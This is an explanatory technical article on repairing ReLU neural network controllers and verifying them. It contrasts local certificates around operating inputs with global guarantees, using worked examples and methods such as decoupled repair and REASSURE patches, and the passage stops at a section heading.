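# Local verification of neural network policies after repair

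## Neural policies, repair and verification: the basic terms

A neural network policy, also called a controller, is a trained function that takes a description of the current state as input and outputs an action. The input x may consist of sensor readings, positions, speeds or recent actions, and the output y may be a steering angle, an acceleration or a motor command. Training adjusts the network's numbers until the outputs come close to recorded examples or earn a high reward in simulation. Neither method guarantees that the outputs will stay within a given limit, so a policy that performs well overall can still output an unsafe action on some inputs, especially those unlike its training data. Its developers can then repair it by changing the trained network so that it meets the limit, while trying to preserve the rest of its behaviour. Afterwards they can run a verifier, a program that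 searches for mathematical proofs about networks, to find out for which inputs the repaired network stays within the limit.

### The policy and its constraints

The usual policy in this literature is a small network of rectified linear units, or ReLUs, a type that most verifiers support, according to Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*. A ReLU passes a positive number on unchanged and turns a negative one into zero: R(z) = max(0, z). A layer with two inputs and two ReLUs computes

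h₁ = R(w₁₁x₁ + w₁₂x₂ + b₁)

h₂ = R(w₂₁x₁ + w₂₂x₂ + b₂)

where the w's are weights and the b's are biases, or in matrix form h = R(Wx + b). The next layer takes h as its input, and the last layer leaves out R so that the output can be negative. With θ for all the weights and biases together, the whole policy is y = π(x; θ). At any given input each ReLU is either on or off, and as long as none of them switches, the output is a linear function of the input. The policy therefore consists of flat pieces joined at creases.

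A safety constraint is a condition that the output has to meet. Written Ψ(x, y), it is a predicate, a statement that is either true or false for a given input and output. Majd, Clark and colleagues (2023), in *Certifiably-correct Control Policies for Safe Learning and Adaptation in Assistive Robotics*, repaired policies for a powered ankle prosthesis against three kinds:

- An output-range constraint: −14 ≤ y ≤ 24, where y is the ankle angle in degrees. The bounds are the same at every input. Majd and colleagues call this a "global constraint", which describes where the rule applies and does not mean that anyone has proved it everywhere.
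- An input-dependent constraint: |y − y′| ≤ 2, where y′ is the previous command and one of the network's inputs. The permitted interval moves with the input.
- An if-then constraint: if the angle of the thigh lies between −2 and −0.5, then y ≤ 1 or y ≥ 3. This keeps the two joint angles out of a combination that a doctor might consider harmful.

All three come down to linear inequalities joined by "and" and "or", a form that optimisation solvers can handle.

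Each of these constraints applies to one output at a time. Meeting them does not guarantee that the closed loop, meaning the policy together with the machine it controls, is safe. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* that a car approaching an obstacle may already be travelling too fast for any braking command to prevent a collision. A proof about the closed loop therefore needs a model of the car as well as of the policy.

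### Two different searches

Verification holds the weights still and searches over inputs. Repair searches over weights. Boetius and colleagues write both as optimisation problems, which makes the difference easy to see. Take a function f that is zero or more exactly when the constraint holds; for the ankle range, f(y) = min(y + 14, 24 − y) will do. Let X be the region of inputs in question. Then:

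Verification: minimise f(π(x; θ)) over all x in X, with θ fixed.

Repair: minimise J(θ) over θ, subject to f(π(x; θ)) ≥ 0 for every x in X.

If the minimum in the first problem is zero or more, the constraint holds throughout X. If it is negative, the input that attains it is a counterexample. In the second problem, J measures how much the repair degrades or changes the network, for instance by the error on the original training data or the distance between the old and new weights.

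Repair is difficult because the constraint must hold for every x in X, and a region contains infinitely many inputs. Many repair methods therefore impose the constraint only on a finite list of samples x₁, …, xₙ. In the prosthesis work the list had 150 entries, and the solver changed the weights of one layer through a mixed-integer quadratic program, an optimisation problem with a quadratic objective in which some variables (here the on-off states of the ReLUs) can only be 0 or 1. Majd and colleagues prove that any solution of the program satisfies Ψ at the samples on which they impose it. The proof takes a line or two, because the constraint at each such sample is one of the program's conditions. The guarantee does not extend to other inputs.

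A policy small enough to check by hand shows how much this leaves open. Let x range from −2 to 2, let the constraint be −1 ≤ y ≤ 1, and let the policy be

y = R(x) − ½R(−x) + b, with b = 0.

The output is x/2 for negative x and x for positive x, so the policy breaks the constraint whenever x is greater than 1. Suppose a test finds the failure at x = 2, where y = 2. The developer could repair it by lowering the bias b from 0 to −1 or by halving the weight on R(x). Either repair changes the output at x = 2 to 1 and gives the developer a valid proof for that sample. Halving the weight turns the policy into y = x/2, which meets the constraint on the whole range. But lowering the bias gives y = x/2 − 1 for negative x, which is below −1 at every negative input, so the negative half of the input range, which was safe before the repair, becomes unsafe.

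If the list of samples had included x = −2, the solver would have rejected the change of bias, but a longer list would still have left gaps between the samples. Keeping the change of weights small is not a sufficient safeguard either. Majd, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Local Repair of Neural Networks Using Optimization*, argue that the smallest change that corrects one input can spoil another, so they keep the original training error in the objective. This lowers the risk without removing it. In the later prosthesis experiments, averaged over 50 runs, the policies repaired for the if-then constraint met it at 93% of the test inputs where the original had failed, while about 0.1% of test inputs went from meeting the constraint to violating it. These are good results for a hard constraint, but they are rates measured on 2,000 held-out inputs and do not guarantee that a repaired policy will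 meet the constraint on other inputs.

### What a change of weights does to an earlier proof

Before the repair, a verifier could have proved that the small policy above meets its constraint for every x from −2 to 1. After the bias change, the policy violates the constraint for all negative x. The old proof was correct, but it applies to a function that is no longer in use. The proof has to be redone unless somebody can show that the new function agrees with the old one on the region, or at least stays within the same bounds.

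Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, count repair among the routine updates that force developers to rerun a slow verifier from scratch. Their tool, IVAN, shortens the second run. It records how the verifier divided the original problem into cases, then starts from a pruned version of that division when verifying the updated network. The average speedup was 2.4 times on image classifiers and 3.8 times on networks for aircraft collision avoidance. IVAN must still prove each remaining case for the new weights, so the new certificate rests on a new proof. *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) takes a similar approach, and repair is one of its intended uses. Its solver goes back through the old proof and checks whether each part still holds. Neither approach has become standard practice. Most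 current verifiers treat every task as a stand-alone problem, according to *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification* (2026).

The one exception is when a verifier replaces each weight with an interval and proves the constraint for all weights inside the intervals at once, as in *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (2021). The proof then holds after any update that keeps the weights inside their intervals. Wider intervals allow larger updates but give looser bounds on the output, and the proof fails if they are too wide. This is of limited help for repair, because the developer would have to choose the intervals before knowing which weights the repair will change and by how much.

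### Three verdicts, and how far to trust them

A verifier takes a network, a region of inputs and a constraint, and returns one of three verdicts. "Proved" means that the constraint holds at every input in the region. "Counterexample" means that the verifier found an input in the region where the constraint fails, and it returns that input. "Unknown" means that the verifier established neither result, for example because it reached its time limit.

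A verifier is sound if it never returns "proved" when the region contains a counterexample. It is complete if, given enough time, it always determines whether the region contains one. (Usage varies: Boetius and colleagues define both words for programs that search for counterexamples, and call such a program complete if it is certain to find one whenever one exists.) Soundness is the property that matters for a certificate. A sound but incomplete verifier is still useful, and it is often much faster, because it encloses the possible outputs in a larger set that is easy to compute. As a result, it sometimes returns "unknown" for a constraint that does hold. For example, y = R(x) − R(x − 1) never exceeds 1 when x is between 0 and 2. A crude method that bounds the two terms separately subtracts the minimum of the second, 0, from the maximum of the first, 2. This gives an upper bound of 2, so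 the method cannot confirm that y ≤ 1.

Complete verifiers get round this by splitting the problem into cases, for example one in which a certain ReLU is on and one in which it is off. The calculation is exact once every ReLU has a fixed state. However, the number of cases can double with each split, and one of the prosthesis policies, with three layers of 32 ReLUs, has up to 2⁹⁶ of them. Good heuristics avoid nearly all of these cases on many problems, but not on every problem, so in practice complete verifiers also return "unknown". *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes a set of 60,000 questions about image classifiers, on which the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, ran with a limit of 1,000 seconds per question. It left 2,994 questions undecided, about 5% overall and 14% for one of the six networks.

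An "unknown" result should not count as evidence of danger. In work by Kresse and colleagues, a controller for a simulated car did nothing unsafe in 1,000 sampled runs, but their analysis of the closed loop failed to certify it. They leave open whether the sampling missed some rare behaviour or the enclosing sets were too loose.

The verdict "proved" also needs some caution, because verifiers are software and have bugs. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a claim of proof is much harder to check when no other tool can decide the same question. To get round this, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, trained 26 networks with 206 planted counterexamples that they made hard for the usual attack methods to find. A verifier is wrong if it reports "proved" where there is a planted counterexample. The test exposed bugs in three established tools: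 α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

The competition awards 10 points for a correct proof or valid counterexample and none for an "unknown", and deducts 150 points for a wrong answer. Even so, eight of the thirteen tools in the 2026 regular track had at least one incorrect result or missing counterexample. Their counts ranged from 1 for α,β-CROWN, which solved 3,164 instances, to 955 for Agate, which its developer describes as an early implementation. A developer who relies on a certificate has good reason to confirm it with a second, independently written verifier.

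Rounding is a subtler problem, because many verification algorithms assume exact real numbers while a deployed network computes with finite precision. The competition's organisers now put counterexamples that violate the output constraint only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ into a separate class, and Ladner and colleagues concede that borderline cases may still change class depending on the details of the computation. Repaired policies are probably more exposed to this than most, because an optimiser that has to bring an output below 24 while changing it as little as possible will tend to stop at exactly 24, just as both repairs of the small policy stopped at exactly 1. At that point, a rounding error can decide whether the constraint holds. Repairing against a slightly tighter bound than the one to be verified leaves some margin for rounding error.

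### The question

After a repair on samples, the developer has a proof for a finite list of inputs, new weights that no earlier proof covers, and a verifier that may not settle a question about a larger region. The common next step is to verify small regions around the inputs that the policy meets in operation. Majd and colleagues describe their repaired policy as "locally safe" on this kind of evidence. Verifying the whole input space is rarer. The competition has a benchmark that requires it, on control tasks with two to six state variables, and its proposers note that most other benchmarks cover only small sets around data points or part of the state space. Is a repaired policy certified only near its operating inputs, and if so, how useful is that certification?

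## What a local certificate says and how it differs from a global guarantee

A developer who reports that a repaired policy π satisfies a constraint Ψ may have proved any of four claims, each stronger than the one before:

- At listed samples: Ψ(xᵢ, π(xᵢ)) holds for i = 1, …, n.
- In neighbourhoods of the samples: for i = 1, …, n, Ψ(x, π(x)) holds for every x with ‖x − xᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε.
- On a stated region R: Ψ(x, π(x)) holds for every x in R.
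- On the whole domain D: Ψ(x, π(x)) holds for every x in D.

The norm ‖x − xᵢ‖∞ is the largest difference between x and xᵢ in any one coordinate, so with two inputs a neighbourhood is a square with sides of length 2ε. A local certificate proves the claim about neighbourhoods, and a global guarantee proves the claim about D. If the neighbourhoods lie inside R and R lies inside D, each claim implies those listed before it but none listed after it.

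A neighbourhood is also a region, but it surrounds a recorded or simulated input. R is usually defined without reference to a particular input, for example as all states in which a robot moves slower than 1 metre per second.

The domain is also partly a choice. Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, distinguish between considering every point of the input space, considering only points that meet a stated condition, and assuming that inputs follow a probability distribution. For a prosthesis, D could be the full range of the sensors or only the combinations of readings that a human leg can produce. The smaller set makes the proof easier, but the guarantee then assumes that no other reading occurs, which a broken sensor can violate. With a distribution, the guarantee gives the probability that the property holds, not a claim that it holds for every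 input. *gRoMA* (2023) describes a tool that computes scores of this kind for classifiers, on the grounds that a system can be robust enough if harmful inputs are sufficiently unlikely.

### A worked example

Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, work through a network with two inputs and two ReLUs that is small enough to solve by hand. With a wider domain, an output bias b and a constraint added, it becomes a policy to repair:

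h₁ = R(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = R(x₁ − x₂)

y = h₁ + h₂ + b, with b = 0

Both inputs range from −3 to 3, and the constraint is y ≤ 3. If both ReLUs are on, the output is 2x₁ + b. If only one is on, it is x₁ + |x₂| + b, and if neither is on, it is b.

At the operating input (2, 0), both ReLUs output 2, so y = 4 and the policy violates the constraint. Lowering b to −1 reduces the output to exactly 3, which repairs the sample. But both ReLUs are active near (2, 0), so the output there is 2x₁ − 1, which exceeds 3 whenever x₁ exceeds 2. Every neighbourhood of (2, 0) contains such inputs, so the certified radius is 0.

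Lowering b to −1.8 gives an output of 2.2 at the sample. The largest output within ε of the sample is 2(2 + ε) − 1.8, or 2.2 + 2ε. This stays at or below 3 as long as ε is at most 0.4, so the certified radius is now 0.4. At (2.5, 0), just outside that radius, the output is 3.2 and the constraint fails. The largest output on the whole domain is 4.2, so the global claim is false.

| Largest output on each set (the limit is 3) | b = 0 | b = −1 | b = −1.8 |
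|---|---|---|---|
| The sample (2, 0) | 4 | 3 | 2.2 |
| All inputs within 0.4 of it | 4.8 | 3.8 | 3 |
| The region −3 ≤ x₁ ≤ 2.4, −2.4 ≤ x₂ ≤ 2.4 | 4.8 | 3.8 | 3 |
| The whole domain | 6 | 5 | 4.2 |

The certified neighbourhood covers less than 2% of the domain. With b = −1.8, the constraint also holds throughout the region in the third row, which covers 72%. The exact share of the domain where it holds is 89%, up from 69% before the repair. The certified neighbourhood is so small because it grows at the same rate in all directions and has to stop at the nearest violation, which here is to the right, even though there are no violations to the left. A small certified radius is therefore poor evidence that the policy is unsafe elsewhere.

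A verifier has no such formula for a real network and can check only one ε at a time. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) points out that a binary search can find the largest radius to any desired precision. For the policy with b = −1.8, a complete verifier would return a counterexample at 0.5, a proof at 0.25, another proof at 0.375 and a counterexample at 0.4375, converging on 0.4. An incomplete verifier might return "unknown" at 0.375, leaving the developer with a certified radius smaller than the true one.

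The example also shows why small neighbourhoods are easier to verify. Within 0.4 of (2, 0), both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ stay between 1.2 and 2.8, so neither ReLU can switch off and a single linear formula describes the policy. Over the whole domain, all four combinations of on and off occur. Katz and colleagues say their verifier, Reluplex, coped better with local questions than with global ones mainly because it could establish early that many ReLUs never switch in a small neighbourhood.

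### Why a repair needs a margin

An optimiser that must satisfy y ≤ 3 at (2, 0) with the smallest possible change to the bias will return b = −1, the repair with radius 0. The prosthesis repair has the same tendency. Majd, Clark and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Robot Learning in Assistive Devices through Neural Network Repair*, note that the constraint may keep an output from reaching its training target, and such an output tends to stop right at the limit. Slight sensor noise, or even a rounding error, can then push it over the limit.

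The tighter limit that guards against rounding errors, y ≤ 3 − m, where m is the margin, also guarantees a minimum radius. If changing each input coordinate by at most r changes the output by at most Lr, the radius is at least m/L. In the example, L is 2, so the margin of 0.8 gives the radius of 0.4.

L depends on the weights, which the repair changes. Multiplying both output weights by 0.55, instead of changing the bias, also gives 2.2 at (2, 0), but it reduces L to 1.1 and raises the radius to about 0.73. Two repairs with the same output at the sample can have quite different certified radii. In practice, the developer has to guess a margin, repair the network, measure the radius with a verifier, and try a larger margin if the radius is too small.

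A margin reduces performance. With b = −1.8, every output falls by 1.8, including those that were already within the limit. Lowering b to −3 would satisfy the constraint on the whole domain, but the output at (2, 0) would be 1, even though 3 was allowed.

### Safety and robustness are different properties

Most work on neural network verification tries to prove local robustness, according to *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026). For a classifier, a network that assigns labels to inputs, local robustness at x₀ means that every input within ε of x₀ receives the same label as x₀. Katz and colleagues also define a numerical version, which requires that the network's confidence in each label change by less than a set tolerance. Local safety means that Ψ holds at every input in the neighbourhood.

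Neither robustness nor safety implies the other. Within 0.4 of (2, 0), the unrepaired policy outputs values between 3.2 and 4.8. If the only decision that matters is whether the output exceeds 3, the policy is perfectly robust there because the decision never changes, but it breaks the constraint at every input. Within 1 of (0.5, 0), the same policy outputs values between 0 and 3, all of which are allowed, even though the output can differ by as much as 2 from its value of 1 at the centre. A proof of robustness proves safety only when combined with a margin. If every output in the neighbourhood is within m of the output at the centre, and the output at the centre is at least m below the limit, then every output is within the limit.

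For classifiers, the closest equivalent of a safety constraint is targeted robustness, which rules out one particular wrong label. Grese and Pasareanu use this term in *Verification of the learned model*, where their example is a network that predicts whether a driver's reaction will be slow, medium or fast. The proof shows that the network will not label a fast driver as slow within a given distance of the original input, but the label may still change from fast to medium.

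The terms "local robustness" and "local safety" overlap in the literature. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (2026) uses "local robustness verification" for proving any condition on the outputs in a region around an input, which includes local safety. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) treats local robustness as one widely studied safety property among others. A reader of a certificate therefore needs to check which formula the verifier proved. Because the two properties have the same form, a tool built for image classifiers can often check a policy's output constraint too.

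Global robustness, in its simplest form, requires that any two inputs within ε of each other receive the same label. This is impossible on a connected domain for a classifier that uses more than one label, because two nearby inputs on opposite sides of the border between labels violate it. Izza and Marques-Silva consider the existing definitions problematic and call efforts at robustness certification futile. Other researchers have weakened the requirement. Katz and colleagues allow small changes in confidence, and Athavale and colleagues compare only inputs that the network classifies with high confidence. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) finds no agreed definition.

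A global safety constraint avoids this difficulty, because y ≤ 3 can hold everywhere. It is also easier to check than global robustness, which compares two inputs and so requires a verifier such as Reluplex to handle two copies of the network at once. In 2017 Katz and colleagues could verify local robustness for networks with several hundred nodes but global robustness only for a few dozen. Athavale and colleagues put the previous state of the art at 15 ReLUs, and their own tool, TwoSafe, handles layers of up to 500. These figures are too pessimistic for output constraints on a repaired policy, because such a constraint involves only one input and one copy of the network. The remaining difficulty is the size of the domain.

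### What the proofs leave open

Researchers in this field are mostly open about the limits of their guarantees. Majd and colleagues ask users to choose samples that represent the application, because their repair guarantees nothing beyond those samples. Adding neighbourhoods extends the guarantee only to points within ε of each sample. Grese and Pasareanu describe the results as guarantees for small regions around individual points, and Athavale and colleagues speak of "partial assurance" that may miss unsafe behaviour elsewhere.

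A proof that a network is robust at one input does not show that it is robust at another. Katz and colleagues took a network from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for aircraft, and checked its robustness within a radius of 0.018 around each of five arbitrary inputs. At the strictest tolerance, which allowed confidence to change by less than 0.01, the network was robust at three of the inputs and not at the other two. Five inputs are enough to show that robustness varies between inputs, but too few to estimate how often it holds.

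Ideally, developers would have a proof for every neighbourhood that matters. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, observe that nobody has a formal description of that set, so developers commonly use the neighbourhoods of a test set instead. They defend this as a way to compare networks but concede that it guarantees nothing about neighbourhoods outside the test set. For a repaired policy, the operating inputs serve as the test set, and the certificate's value depends on coverage, the share of later inputs that fall inside the certified neighbourhoods.

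### When a global guarantee is within reach

A "global constraint" like the fixed range for the prosthetic ankle can have only a local certificate. When Majd and colleagues ran a verifier on a constraint of this type, they checked it within 0.5 and then within 1 of chosen samples. Conversely, a constraint whose bounds change with the input can have a global guarantee.

An output-range constraint happens to be the easiest kind to guarantee globally, because the developer can clamp the output, that is, replace any value beyond a bound with the bound itself. If z is the output of the original network, the clamped ankle command is

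y = −14 + R(z + 14) − R(z − 24).

The clamp gives y = z for z between −14 and 24, −14 below that range, and 24 above it. The proof consists of these three cases and needs no verifier. It holds for any weights, so it remains valid after every later repair. Unlike lowering the bias or scaling the weights, the clamp leaves permitted outputs unchanged. But the policy stops responding to its inputs wherever the clamp is active. In the worked example, the output would be exactly 3 on the 31% of the domain where it used to be too high.

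The limit on the change from one command to the next, |y − y′| ≤ 2, can be handled the same way, with bounds y′ − 2 and y′ + 2, because the previous command y′ is one of the inputs. The if-then constraint, which requires y ≤ 1 or y ≥ 3 whenever the thigh angle lies in a certain band, is harder to handle. A clamp that moves forbidden outputs to the nearer bound would make the command jump from 1 to 3 as z passes 2. Majd and colleagues reject another repair method for robot control because it makes the network discontinuous.

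A ReLU network is continuous, so if its domain includes every combination of readings within the band, its output cannot go from 1 to 3 without passing through the values in between. It can satisfy the constraint on the whole band only by staying on one side of the forbidden values. If walking requires ankle angles on both sides, no ReLU policy can have the global guarantee, and local certificates around inputs on either side are the most a developer can obtain without narrowing the domain.

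Where a clamp does not help, the developer can try to verify the full domain. Katz and colleagues suggest dividing it into smaller domains and checking each on a separate machine, so that the proofs together cover the full domain. This is realistic when the network has few inputs. ACAS Xu networks have five, and dividing each input's range into ten intervals produces 100,000 boxes. The prosthesis policy receives a window of ten readings from four signals, about 40 numbers, and even halving each range produces more than a trillion boxes.

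Verifiers can also split on the states of the ReLUs, so the number of inputs is not a strict limit. Still, *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) notes that difficult properties often cannot be verified within a reasonable computing budget. As a compromise, *Repairing Neural Networks for Safety in Robotic Systems using Predictive Models* (Majd, Clark and colleagues, 2024) proposes verifying a chosen operating domain broader than the samples and adding any violations to the repair set.

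### Why a clamp does not make the system safe

Even a global guarantee about a policy's outputs does not establish how the controlled system behaves over time. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines safety for whole trajectories, the sequences of states that a system passes through. A system is safe if, from every starting state in the permitted set S₀, its state xₜ stays outside the unsafe set Sᵤ at every time step t. The policy's output appears in this definition only through its effect on the next state.

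For example, a policy might add y litres to a 10-litre tank at each step, with y clamped to the range from −1 to 1. If the policy always outputs 1, it obeys its constraint at every input in the domain, but an initially empty tank overflows at the eleventh step. The output constraint y ≤ 10 − x, where x is the current content, would prevent this. Such a constraint is much harder to find for a machine that has momentum or that people push against. The developer then usually needs an invariant set, which is a set of states that the closed loop never leaves.

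The prosthesis is a machine of this kind. Its ankle contains a flexible mechanism alongside the motor, and Majd and colleagues warn that either the wearer or the controller could drive it into its hard limits and damage it. A clamp keeps the commanded angle between −14 and 24 degrees, but the wearer's weight could still bend the ankle further.

Majd and colleagues (2024) therefore constrained the predicted consequences of commands as well as the commands themselves. In one experiment, the policy set the forward and turning speeds of a simulated robot driving through a hospital. Fixed limits on these speeds cannot express "do not collide", because a speed that is harmless in an open corridor can cause a crash next to a wall. The repair instead penalised actions that a second model, using the robot's range sensors, predicted would lead to a collision at the next time step. Across 200 test trajectories,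 the average share of safe samples rose from 74.4% to 97.8%. This is a large improvement, but it is a measured rate rather than a guarantee, and the repair can prevent only the collisions that the second model predicts.

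## Repair methods that guarantee a region, and what they change outside it

Some repair methods prove the constraint for infinitely many inputs while computing the repair, so part of the local certificate exists before a separate verifier runs. Most of these methods rely on a ReLU policy being piecewise linear. On each linear piece, the output reaches its largest and smallest values at the corners, so a limit that holds at the corners also holds at every input between them. This is also true of a limit that varies linearly with the input, such as |y − y′| ≤ 2.

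The two-input policy from the worked example, y = R(x₁ + x₂) + R(x₁ − x₂) with the constraint y ≤ 3, has four such pieces, called linear regions. They are triangles that meet at (0, 0), and their other corners are the corners of the domain. The output is 6 at (3, 3) and (3, −3), and 0 at the other three corners. If the repair may change only the output layer, y = v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + b, the constraint holds on the whole domain exactly when

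6v₁ + b ≤ 3, 6v₂ + b ≤ 3 and b ≤ 3.

Finding the smallest repair is then a linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, which standard solvers handle quickly. The repair with the smallest sum of absolute changes is v₁ = v₂ = ½ with b = 0. The repaired policy never exceeds 3, so the developer has a global guarantee without running a verifier, but the repair halves every output.

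### Keeping the corners still

That calculation was easy because changing the output layer does not affect when the ReLUs switch. Changing an earlier layer moves the creases and, with them, the corners. To avoid this, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, convert the policy into a "decoupled" network with two copies of the weights. One copy, the activation channel, runs the original network and records which ReLUs are on. The other, the value channel, computes the output, but its ReLUs take their on-off states from the activation channel, whatever their own inputs are.

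Before the repair the two copies are identical, and the decoupled network computes the same function as the original. The repair changes one layer of the value channel only. The creases therefore stay where they were, and at any fixed input the output is a linear function of the changed weights. To repair a polytope (a region with flat faces, such as a box or a triangle), the algorithm proceeds in four steps:

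1. Divide the polytope into the network's linear regions.
2. List the corners of each region, counting a shared corner once for every region it belongs to.
3. At each corner v, impose the constraint on N(v) + JΔ, where N(v) is the original output, Δ is the change of weights and J holds the derivatives of the output at v with respect to those weights.
4. Solve the linear program for the smallest Δ, measured either by the largest single change or by the sum of the absolute changes.

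Any solution meets the constraint throughout the polytope. If there is no solution, no change to that layer of the value channel would work, and the developer can try another layer. The polytope version needs piecewise-linear activation functions, such as ReLUs. For a finite list of points, the method also allows smooth functions such as tanh, and it scales much further. Sotoudeh and Thakur corrected an image classifier with 727,626 parameters on 752 difficult images in under ten minutes, but its accuracy on ordinary images fell by 5.3 percentage points.

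Dividing up the polytope takes the most computation. A network with m units can be expected to have about mⁿ linear regions on an n-dimensional polytope, and the algorithm that Sotoudeh and Thakur used handles only one or two dimensions. They argue that many useful polytopes are low-dimensional. In one experiment they took a classifier of handwritten digits and drew lines from clean images to foggy versions of the same images, so each line contained every degree of fog in between. Repairing the last layer on 100 lines, with 16,024 corners, took 18 seconds. It raised accuracy on foggy test images from 19.5% to 65.5% and lowered accuracy on clean ones by 5.9 points. One run of ordinary fine-tuning did better on both counts, with a gain of 60 points and a loss of 3.2, so the reason to prefer the provable repair here is its guarantee on the lines, which fine-tuning does not provide.

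Sotoudeh and Thakur's other polytope experiment is closer to control. They took a five-input ACAS Xu network that violated a safety property and repaired it on ten two-dimensional slices of the input space in 21 seconds. The repair broke none of 5,466 sampled inputs that the network had previously got right, and it corrected 5,176 of 5,466 counterexamples outside the slices. However, slices have a serious drawback for a local certificate, because a two-dimensional slice of a five-dimensional input space contains no neighbourhood of any input. The property still fails at the remaining 290 counterexamples outside the slices.

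The constraint also has to fit a linear program, which cannot encode "or". The ACAS Xu property allowed either of two advisories, so Sotoudeh and Thakur replaced it with a stricter one that fixed the advisory at each corner. For the if-then constraint on the prosthetic ankle, y ≤ 1 or y ≥ 3, the developer would likewise have to choose one side for each linear region and hold all its corners to that side.

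### Jumps, and changes far from the region

Fu and Li (2021) object in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* that decoupling makes the network discontinuous. The one-input policy from the first section, y = R(x) − ½R(−x) with outputs limited to between −1 and 1, shows how. If the solver minimises the largest single change in the hidden layer, it lowers both the weight and the bias of the first ReLU by ⅓. The output for positive x becomes ⅔x − ⅓. An ordinary ReLU with this weight and bias would stay off until x reached ½, but in the decoupled network it is on as soon as x is positive, so the output jumps from 0 to −⅓ at x = 0.

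The proof holds despite the discontinuity because the algorithm checks a shared corner separately for each region, but Majd and colleagues' objection to discontinuous robot policies still applies. Repairing the output layer avoids the discontinuity, since all the ReLUs before it still receive their old inputs.

Fu and Li also object that the repair, like any change of weights, can alter distant outputs. To measure this, they used a simplified collision avoidance network with three inputs. The network was supposed to advise "strong right" when another aircraft was near and approaching from the left, but it failed to in 87 linear regions. They also found 79 linear regions in which it obeyed the mirror-image rule for aircraft approaching from the right. When they used the decoupled method to repair all 87 faulty regions, changing the first hidden layer broke none of the 79 correct regions, although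 repairs of fewer faulty regions had broken up to 8% of them. Changing the last layer broke 66%.

These results look much worse than those from the ACAS Xu experiment, in which a last-layer repair broke no sampled input. The measure may explain part of the difference, since a whole region counts as incorrect if it contains a single violation. The figures also come from the developers of a competing method.

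Tao and colleagues later developed a successor, APRNN, which keeps the network's original architecture. A repaired ReLU network therefore has no jumps and no second copy of the weights, though its outputs can still change far from the repaired region. According to *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Chi, Ma and colleagues, 2024), APRNN also imposes the constraint at the corners of the input region, and the number of corners grows exponentially with the number of inputs. For the prosthesis policy, a single neighbourhood would have about 2⁴⁰ corners.

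### A patch for one linear region

Fu and Li's own method, REASSURE, leaves the original weights alone and adds a second network, the patch, whose output is zero almost everywhere except on the faulty linear region. It works for ReLU networks and for others that compute continuous functions made of flat pieces, including common image classifiers. The construction has four steps:

1. Find the linear region A that contains the faulty input. The on-off state of each ReLU at that input gives a linear inequality aᵢ·x ≤ cᵢ, and A is the set of inputs that satisfy all k inequalities.
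2. Find a correction p(x), a linear function plus a constant, such that the policy's output plus p(x) meets the constraint everywhere on A. A linear program picks a correction whose largest absolute value on A is as small as possible.
3. Build a support network S(x) that equals 1 on A and falls to 0 just outside it. Its building block is g(s) = R(γs + 1) − R(γs), which is 1 when s is at least 0, is 0 when s is at most −1/γ, and rises in a straight line in between. The support network adds up one such term for each inequality: S(x) = R(g(c₁ − a₁·x) + … + g(cₖ − aₖ·x) − k + 1).
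4. Add the patch R(p + KS − K) − R(−p + KS − K) to the policy's output, where K is at least as large as |p| anywhere in the domain.

On A, S is 1 and the patch reduces to R(p) − R(−p) = p. Where S is 0, the inputs to the two ReLUs are p − K and −p − K. Neither is positive, so the patch outputs zero.

A correction p always exists, because p can at worst cancel the policy's slope and replace its output with a permitted constant. The decoupled method does not guarantee a solution, and in the ACAS Xu experiment only the last layer had one. Fu and Li also give a version of REASSURE's linear program that uses only the region's inequalities, not its corners, so the method can handle regions with hundreds of dimensions. Chi and colleagues are therefore not quite right to count REASSURE among the methods that need the corners.

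In the two-input example, the faulty input (2, 0) lies in the triangle where x₁ ≥ |x₂| and the output is 2x₁. The correction has to lower the output at (3, 3) from 6 to 3, so its largest magnitude must be at least 3, and p = −x₁ attains this minimum. With this correction, the policy outputs x₁ on the triangle. The certified radius at (2, 0), counting only inputs inside the domain, is 1.5, compared with 0.4 after the bias was lowered to −1.8. The constraint holds on about 88% of the domain, compared with 89% after the bias change. The triangles above and below also contain violations, and each needs its own patch.

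If two neighbouring regions were each patched separately, both patches would act on the shared border and correct it twice. REASSURE avoids this by applying the first region's correction to both regions, then adding the difference between the two corrections on the second region only.

#### What the patch leaves unchanged

For any value of γ, the patch is exactly zero at every input that violates one of the inequalities by at least 1/γ. The repaired policy is unchanged at those inputs, so any proof a verifier had already found for them remains valid.

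The patch fades out across a thin strip around the region. Fu and Li prove that if γ is large enough, a neighbouring linear region that met the constraint before the repair still meets it afterwards. They leave finding how large γ must be to future work. Until then, developers should verify the strip separately for the value of γ they choose.

In the collision avoidance test, REASSURE repaired all 87 regions in 2.5 seconds and broke none of the 79 correct ones. The repaired network was 97.8% accurate on the training data, compared with 97.9% for the original network and 85.6% after decoupled repair of the first layer.

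#### Three costs of patching

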